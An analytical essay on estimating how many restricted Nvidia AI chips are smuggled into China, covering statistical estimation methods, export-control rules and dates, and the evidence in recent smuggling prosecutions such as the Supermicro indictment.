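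After this adjustment, the geometric midpoints give about 144,000 chips for 2024 and 121,000 for 2025, or 265,000 in total. The published resale estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Part of the gap is a difference in units, since a Blackwell GPU counts as more than one H100. In Epoch AI's overall results, 466,000 chips equal 663,000 H100-equivalents. The rest probably comes from the higher limit during the H20 ban and from a few very large vendors, who raise the total well above the midpoint figure.

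#### The diversion and combined estimates

Epoch AI's diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI starts from published allegations, reduces the alleged quantities to allow for errors and for chips that never reached China, and then scales up for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the main unknown. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

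Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure even though Epoch AI gives more weight to diversion. This happens because it averages random draws from two skewed distributions, as a small invented example shows. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, so that both have a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results:

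200,000; 350,000; 350,000; 500,000; 800,000; 800,000; 950,000; 950,000; 1,400,000

The median is now 800,000, and the interval is narrower because extreme values have become rarer. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but they partly overlap. The deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips are among the cases used in the diversion estimate, and they also help set the upper limit on vendors' sales in the resale estimate. They make up only about 3% of the alleged diversion but have a large influence on the resale estimate.

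### Why agreement between the models is weak confirmation

A third estimate comes from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who took the CNAS figure for 2024 as the starting point for a projection for 2025. Epoch AI compared all three and found them fairly close, especially in the number of chips:

| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
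| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The similar estimates from CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk are not independent. Epoch AI writes that the CNAS model "strongly inspired" its resale estimate, and for 2024 the two use the same vendor range and almost the same range for sales. ChinaTalk's projection builds on the CNAS result.

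If most of the 70 vendors were brokers advertising the same few owners' goods, and the right range for 2024 was 10 to 40 sellers instead of 38 to 150, the middle value would fall from 75 to 20. The CNAS estimate for shell companies and Epoch AI's resale estimate for that year would both fall by almost three quarters and would still agree with each other.

The diversion estimate is better confirmation because it doesn't depend on the number of vendors. Its median of 530,000 is reasonably close to the resale median of 700,000. However, two alleged cases account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in the list it is based on, and the detection rate is so uncertain that a wide range of resale estimates would have seemed to agree with it. The diversion estimate makes a total of a few thousand chips very hard to believe, but it can't show whether the resale estimate is too high by a factor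 of two.

### Capture–recapture with lists of vendors

The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors, and so did Grunewald and Fist. The similar counts would be much more informative if they had compared names. If 60 vendors were on both lists, the searches probably found most of the vendors who advertise. If only 10 were, there must be many more that neither search found.

Capture–recapture turns this idea into an estimate. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by tagging some fish, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have tags. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, used it to check how much of the customer feedback on illegal online markets they had collected. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of two accounts searching one site, but with vendors instead of listings.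 If two lists have 70 vendors each and 60 in common, the estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 60, or about 82, compared with 490 if they have only 10 in common.

*Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) describes the assumption that the lists are independent as difficult to meet in practice. It would almost certainly fail in the GPU trade, because some vendors advertise widely and others hardly at all.

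Suppose there are 150 vendors in total (the numbers are again invented). Fifty of them advertise heavily, and each list finds 80% of these. The other 100 are discreet, and each list finds 10% of them. Each list then has 40 heavy advertisers and 10 discreet vendors, or 50 in total. About 32 heavy advertisers and one discreet vendor appear on both lists:

50 × 50 ÷ 33 ≈ 76

The estimate is only half the true number, and the vendors it misses may be those with the largest deals. The estimate would instead be too high if one list came from Taobao and the other from public tenders, and vendors tended to specialise in one or the other, because few names would appear on both lists.

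With a third list, researchers can estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other. HRDAG (2013), a group that estimates the number of unrecorded killings in conflicts, uses three or more lists for this reason. For GPU vendors, one list could come from searching shops and forums, another from tender records and a third from walking through the electronics markets in Shenzhen.

#### Using one list

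A researcher with only one list can use the number of times each vendor appears. *Estimating the Prostitution Population in the Netherlands and Belgium* applies this method to reviews of sex workers on a commercial website. It uses an estimator named after the statistician Daniel Zelterman, which depends mainly on how many people appear exactly once and exactly twice. In its basic form, the calculation is:

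λ = 2 × (number seen twice) ÷ (number seen once)

estimated total = number seen at all ÷ (1 − e^−λ)

Suppose a year of searches finds new posts by 70 vendors, of whom 40 post once, 15 post twice and 15 post more often. Then λ is 0.75 and the estimated total is about 133 vendors.

Scam accounts would badly inflate this estimate. A fraudster who opens a new account for each victim appears as several vendors, each seen once. If 20 of the 40 single posts came from such accounts, the real figures would be 50 vendors, with 20 seen once. λ would then be 1.5 and the estimate about 64, less than half the earlier figure. Statisticians call an excess of single sightings "one-inflation", and Tuoto, Di Cecco and Tancredi warn in *Bayesian one-inflated models for population size estimation* that ignoring it can lead to an overestimate when counting illegal populations.

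#### What the method would need

Each list would need a reliable vendor identifier, such as a company registration number, because shop names are easy to change. The lists should also cover the same few months. The vendors Reuters met in Huaqiangbei were gone six months later, and lists made before and after such a change would share too few vendors.

Even then, the estimate would be rough. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, tested three versions of capture–recapture on simulated markets with a known number of listings. The simple formula was wrong by 22% to 36% on average, depending on how often and how thoroughly they collected data. A version that allows for arrivals and departures was wrong by 8% when they collected a lot of data every two weeks, but by 34% when they did so every three months.

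An error of 30% in the number of vendors would be acceptable, since the range now used is 38 to 150, though sales per vendor would remain just as uncertain. Applying capture–recapture to the serial numbers of machines would avoid this problem by estimating the number of machines directly. But researchers would need two large sets of legible serial numbers from unrelated sources, and most vendors hide their serial numbers.

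### Counting completed sales

Researchers who study illegal drug markets on the dark web can estimate sales from buyer feedback, which is a better measure than the number of listings. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) collected pages from Silk Road, a site where people bought drugs anonymously with bitcoin. Buyers had to leave feedback after each purchase, so each piece of feedback indicated at least one sale. Christin multiplied the feedback counts by the prices to estimate total sales of about $1.2 million a month.

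The feedback also showed that sales were concentrated, with the top 100 sellers receiving about 60% of all feedback. The method missed listings that only chosen customers could see and deals in which buyers paid the seller directly. These gaps would be much larger for GPU servers, because nearly all of those sales happen off the site.

Soska and Christin later applied the method to 16 markets. Their results for Silk Road were consistent with the $214 million in total sales that US prosecutors calculated from bitcoin records for the founder's trial. They also showed that assuming sales rise in line with listings can lead to a large overestimate of growth. On a market called Evolution, the average listing brought in $85.14 a day in early July 2014 but $19.42 by September, after new vendors and listings had arrived.

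Cuevas and colleagues had a rare chance to check this kind of estimate against actual sales, because Dutch police had seized the internal database of Hansa, another dark-web market. Hansa's buyers often didn't leave reviews. From pages collected from the public site, the researchers estimated total sales at $13.1 million. With every review in the database, the estimate would have been $27.4 million. Actual sales recorded in the database were $50.1 million, almost four times the original estimate.

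Missing pages caused about 39% of the shortfall on Hansa, and relying on reviews to count sales caused the rest. In simulations, a single round of collection typically captured only 14% of a market's contents, and two rounds captured about 30%. These percentages don't apply directly to a keyword search on Taobao, but they are a reason not to rely on one search. The pages the researchers found were also unrepresentative, because they had lower prices and more views than the pages they missed. The researchers found vendors more reliably than listings, which is mildly encouraging for models that start from a vendor count.

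#### Applying the method in China

Estimating sales from reviews could work for gaming cards on Taobao or JD.com, where buyers pay through the site and can leave reviews. A researcher would need to save the reviews every few days, match them to a particular card and find out what share of buyers write one. Suppose listings for blower-style RTX 5090s gain 300 reviews in a month. Vendors sold 900 cards if one buyer in three leaves a review, but 3,000 if only one in ten does. To choose between these figures, the researcher would need records from some of the shops or from the platform itself.

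Some Chinese sellers pay people to place fake orders and write reviews so that their shops appear higher in search results, a practice called 刷单. The number of reviews usually gave a minimum for sales on the dark-web markets, but it might not on Taobao, because some of the reviews could come from fake orders.

For eight-GPU servers, the closest thing to a buyer's review is a public tender with an announced winner. The buyer publishes it, and it can give the date, model, quantity and price. If researchers added up the quantities in every such tender for restricted GPUs in a year, they would have a minimum for purchases by universities and government bodies, apart from any contracts that suppliers failed to fulfil. To extend that figure to the whole market, they would need to know what share of smuggled servers goes to public buyers, but private companies don't have to publish what they buy.

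## From a genuine chip to an export violation

Estimates based on vendor counts rest on the assumption that the restricted GPUs on sale in China were smuggled. This is reasonable for the newest models, but a genuine A100 on Taobao may have entered the country lawfully. Even if a B300 was smuggled, its sale in China doesn't show who smuggled it or whether its first buyer knew where it was going.

### Lawful origins

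Some chips reached China before the United States required a licence for them. Grunewald and Fist note that the small lots of A100s that reporters found in 2023 could have come from stockpiles built up before the October 2022 controls. On 25 October 2023, BIS released the rule that ended lawful sales of the A800 and H800, and it took effect on 17 November, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. A researcher therefore needs to know the exact date on which an A800 crossed the border that autumn. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, so the date of the public rule isn't always the date from which an exporter needed a licence.

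Listings for chips made for China are the most likely to have an innocent explanation. Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped a million H20s in 2024, about seven times their median estimate for all chips smuggled that year. An H20 on a second-hand site is therefore much more likely to be a lawful import than a smuggled one.

Licensed sales are a third possible origin, so far mainly for the H200. A licence can carry conditions, and US law covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. If a licence forbids resale and the approved company sells a few servers to a broker, the resale is unlawful even though the import was lawful.

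Used equipment is harder to judge. A Chinese data centre that bought A100s in 2021 may now be replacing them, and those cards are lawful imports. But data centres in Europe and the United States are retiring A100s too, and the export rules cover second-hand chips. Wear on a card doesn't show where it was used. An old purchase invoice or a Chinese company's asset sticker would be better evidence that the card has been in China for years, though both are easy to forge.

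### A test based on dates

A genuine chip can't have entered China before Nvidia made it, and it is very unlikely to have entered before the model went on sale (its release date). Production starts before sales do, so either of those two dates can come first, but the import date must follow both:

import date ≥ the later of the release date and the production date

The chip needed no licence only if it was imported before the licence requirement began. If Nvidia released the model after that date, no unit could have entered China lawfully without a licence, and the same is true of any unit made after that date. If Nvidia released the model and made the unit before the requirement began, the unit could still have entered China afterwards, so the researcher needs an import record.

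The date when an export license became required depends on the exact model. The complaint against Yuan gives two technical limits: a total processing performance of 4,800, or one of 1,600 combined with a performance density of 5.92. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the first limit. The A800 scores the same, but the 2022 rule didn't cover it because that rule applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips. The H20 scores about 2,370, which is below the first limit, and its performance density is too low to meet the second, but Washington still restricted it in April 2025.

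| Model | On sale from | Licence needed from | Could enter without a licence | Known licensed sales to China | A genuine one on the mainland in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | October 2022 | For over two years | None found | Unclear without an import record |
| H100 | March 2023 | October 2022 | Never | None found | Probably diverted |
| H200 | 2024 | October 2022 | Never | Yes, in 2026 | Licensed or diverted |
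| B300 | 2025 | October 2022 | Never | None; still barred | Almost certainly diverted |

For the A100, the test is often inconclusive. A card with a production date of April 2021 might have spent five years in a Beijing data centre, or it might have arrived much later. The US Department of Justice has alleged in another case that conspirators exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. A production date in 2023 would show that the vendor's card was exported after the controls began.

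The H100 went on sale about five months after the first controls, so an H100 in China can't be stock left over from before them. It could have been exported under an undisclosed licence, since BIS doesn't normally publish the licences it grants. This became slightly more plausible once the US began licensing the H200, a better chip, but the published approvals cover only the H200.

For the H200, the date of the listing matters more than the production date. The United States began allowing sales of some less powerful chips under licence in December 2025, according to Gizmodo, and very few H200s had shipped by July 2026. An H200 that a vendor photographed in Shenzhen in 2025 therefore can't be licensed. An H200 offered in November 2026 could be, although companies that waited months for their allocation have little reason to sell it. Only the first buyer's name would show whether that chip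 was exported under licence or illegally.

The B300 is the clearest case. Nvidia released it long after the export controls began, and the US still bars its export to China. Someone must therefore have broken or evaded the rules to get one to the mainland or Hong Kong, which the rules also cover. Such exports may also break laws outside the US. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over B300 exports to China. In January 2025, Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of misrepresenting the destination of $390 million worth of AI servers.

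### The records that link a device to an exporter

A dates test can show that a violation probably happened, but to build a case, investigators must also identify the people involved. A typical listing contains none of the data that Grunewald and Fist define as leading directly to enforcement: the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people in the transaction, and the devices' serial numbers.

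| Missing link | Useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The device | Serial number, production date | The vendor, Nvidia, the server maker |
| The first buyer | Invoice, packing list, warranty file | Nvidia, the server maker, distributors |
| The foreign purchaser | Purchase order, end-user certificate, data-centre lease | The server maker, distributors, the purchaser |
| The importer | Customs declaration, bill of lading, tax receipt | Chinese customs, freight companies, the importer |
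| The buyer's knowledge | Messages, payments, false papers | Phones, banks, cooperating witnesses |

A legible serial number in a listing could help trace a GPU board through the supply chain. Nvidia's records should show which server maker received the board, and the server maker's records should show which machine it went into and who ordered that machine. If the customer was a Malaysian cloud company that promised to use the server in Johor, BIS could ask to see it there. A researcher can start this search by sending the number to Nvidia, the server maker or BIS, but can't make any of them answer.

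The serial number would not show what the first buyer knew. A Malaysian company might have sold the server in good faith to a local customer who then exported it. The company's knowledge matters because a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist report that it is reluctant to do so. They argue that the law therefore encourages companies to learn as little as possible about where their chips end up. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate obvious warning signs.

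Bank records can provide some of the evidence. In the case against Greg Lui, the Californian server dealer arrested in October 2026, prosecutors allege that his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) also describes one alleged order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. Shipping companies normally charge to move servers rather than buy them, so these payments are a good reason to ask who the real customer was.

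### The New Jersey warehouse

The allegations in the complaint against Yuan and in the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, who owned a Brooklyn technology company, show how investigators can connect chips to people even when someone has hidden the labels.

In May 2025, federal agents learned of pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels with stickers for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of them said this was for "export purposes". The agents eventually detained goods worth about $30 million, including 91 H200 baseboards and 20 A100 baseboards. A baseboard is the part of a server that holds eight linked GPUs, so these 111 had room for 888 GPUs. Because of the altered labels, the agents couldn't identify the part number or model of another 23 baseboards even with the hardware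 in front of them, so a researcher couldn't have identified them from a photo.

Investigators relied on other records instead. A shipping company's export filings described earlier goods as "adapters" that needed no licence and gave a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The American company named in the filings had an address at a co-working space, where nobody had heard of it. A bill of lading named a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Group" items. The agents inferred that this earlier shipment contained GPUs because its false description matched the others. That inference is strong but not certain, much like a researcher's conclusion that two listings show the same carton.

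The alleged smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million to get them back. Before paying, they sent six inspectors with an inventory that listed the 91 H200 baseboards, which tied them to the shipment. A member of their group chat had asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors didn't mention China, and Yuan agreed. Unlike a photo of a server, that message is evidence of knowledge.

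### Listings and messages in enforcement

None of the court papers and official announcements in the cases described here traces an investigation to a public listing. The New Jersey investigation moved forward because a warehouse company's representative talked to the agents and gave them photos. Investigators may still use listings to find leads without saying so, since agents usually leave much of what they know out of an affidavit. But no documented example supports the claim that adverts for restricted GPUs lead to prosecutions.

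Private messages are much more common as evidence, and some resemble listings. Gong allegedly organised the relabelling through a group chat whose name meant "stick labels in warehouses". Members posted photos of eight-GPU baseboards, instructions for covering the barcodes, and a table of shipments. The shipment numbers had the same format as those on the warehouse's delivery orders, so investigators could link the photos to an address, a date and a pallet. This made them far more useful than similar photos on Xianyu.

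The same complaint also mentions public videos, which helped to show what one of the workers knew rather than what anyone had for sale. He told agents that he had watched videos on Chinese platforms explaining that such chips couldn't be exported to China, and that he suspected he was relabelling the same items.

The closest thing to an advert appears in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, which describes an alleged plan to send servers to China through Thailand. In March 2024 one defendant, Matthew Kelly, drafted a message to recruit business partners. It mentioned customers in China, called China a banned country for distribution, and promised millions of dollars in profit per order. In an exchange that prosecutors quote in support of the charges, another defendant, Stanley Zheng, told him to remove every mention of China because it would attract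 the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng replied that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

A listing could be used similarly if its author were within reach of US law. An advert by a Californian dealer offering delivery in Shenzhen would be evidence of intent, while the same advert from a Shenzhen shopkeeper would mostly help to identify the shopkeeper's supplier.

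### The Supermicro indictment

The March 2026 indictment of three people linked to Supermicro is the most detailed public account of a large alleged diversion. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. They allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

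Prosecutors relied on records from almost every stage of the supply chain, including purchase orders, false end-user documents, shipping arrangements, surveillance footage and encrypted messages, but not on public listings. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says the defendants also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it seem that the customer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

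The messages matter most for proving knowledge, but some are stronger evidence than others. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Liaw urged the customer to hurry orders before new export rules due on 13 May 2025, which an honest salesperson might also do. He also allegedly replied with sobbing emojis when a broker sent him a link about arrests for chip smuggling, then carried on, which is harder to explain innocently. Messages about delivery addresses in China, which prosecutors say they also have, would be stronger still.

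Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw and Chang or confirm every number in the indictment.

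One uncertainty is how much reached China. The customer bought roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that most of the rest did too, without giving a figure. Epoch AI therefore allows for anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

### Dummy servers and physical checks

Supermicro's compliance team had noticed the customer's rapid growth, put shipments on hold and ordered audits. The defendants allegedly got around these checks. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor in 2024. For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun planned to use about 100 workers, forklifts and a shuttle bus to set up replica servers. He later told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. The person responsible for checking them was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at the customer's expense.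 In December, Sun allegedly introduced himself to a Commerce Department inspector as "Michael" from the customer's law firm.

An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers can't detect good replicas. Switching on a random sample of units would work much better. If half the units are replicas, the chance that five randomly chosen units are all real is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If only one unit in ten is a replica, five tests would miss the fraud 59% of the time, and it would take about 30 tests to cut that chance to 4%. The method requires an honest inspector who chooses the units, and a warehouse with enough power to run them.

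Listings could help auditors investigate diversion. If an auditor reads a serial number on a server in Southeast Asia and the same number appears in a new video from Shenzhen that week, at least one of the labels must be false. The vendor might have copied the number from an old photo, so the match wouldn't prove diversion, but the auditor would know which server to switch on.

### Making a listed device traceable

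Two of Grunewald and Fist's proposals would make such a comparison easier. Under an ownership notification rule, companies would tell BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip. If the notices included serial numbers, BIS could use the number in a listing to find the chip's last declared owner without asking each company in turn. That owner would then have to explain how the chip got to Shenzhen. A smuggler wouldn't declare the final sale, so BIS would know to investigate what happened between the last notice and the listing.

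Location verification would help date a diversion. If monthly checks showed that a chip was outside China until it stopped responding in June, a July listing would be consistent with diversion between the last successful check and the listing. A chip can also stop responding because it has broken or been put in storage, so a missed check alone would be weak evidence.

Both systems would need a legible identifier in the listing, and vendors already tend to hide identifiers. Neither system would be much use for chips sold before it began, including most of those now on sale in China.

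### Nvidia's response

Nvidia argues that data centres built from smuggled products are a bad investment, technically and economically, because it provides service and support only for authorised products. Sellers offer their own after-sales support, and Chinese repairers work on chips that Nvidia won't service. The lack of official support may also protect smugglers, because an owner who asked Nvidia for help would have to reveal the server's serial number.

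Buyers pay several times the American price, so they evidently think the machines are useful. Nvidia may still be right about reliability, because keeping thousands of GPUs working together is much harder than running one server, and nobody has published failure rates for large clusters of smuggled chips.

Nvidia also defends its checks on customers. In December 2025 it called reports of this kind of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, after the charges against Zheng and Kelly, Nvidia said the case showed that its checks work, because the would-be smugglers got no GPUs from it. The alleged facts support Nvidia. The group ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and paid more than $20 million in advance, but the deal collapsed after Nvidia couldn't verify the supposed Thai user. But one failed attempt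 doesn't show how many others succeed, and Sun's guilty plea makes it hard to maintain that large schemes are far-fetched.

### What open sales say about the controls

Grunewald and Fist treat the listings, together with press reports and other evidence, as a sign that the controls "are not currently working as intended". They had good grounds in 2024, because press reports suggested that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which would mean the controls weren't much of an obstacle.

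The opposing argument also draws on evidence from this market. Many vendors deal in dozens of chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. By late 2026 the premium for a B300 server was very high, which suggests that Chinese buyers couldn't get nearly as many as they wanted. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, said in 2024 that the chip bans were the company's problem and that money never had been.

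Both arguments have weaknesses. Outsiders see small lots, while the Supermicro case concerns billions of dollars' worth of servers that no listing revealed. A high premium can come from rising demand as well as from tighter controls. The Supermicro indictment can support either view, since FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, presents it both as evidence of China's efforts to get around the controls and as a major success for law enforcement.

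Much of the disagreement about whether export controls are working is about their aim. If the aim is to keep every restricted chip out of China, one genuine B300 in Shenzhen shows failure, but the quantity matters if the aim is to leave Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. The share of China's computing power suggests a serious leak, but the share of the world's is compatible with controls that still hold China back.

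Open selling is weak evidence for either figure. Vendors in China risk little by advertising, so they would probably advertise whether smugglers brought in 10,000 chips a year or 500,000.
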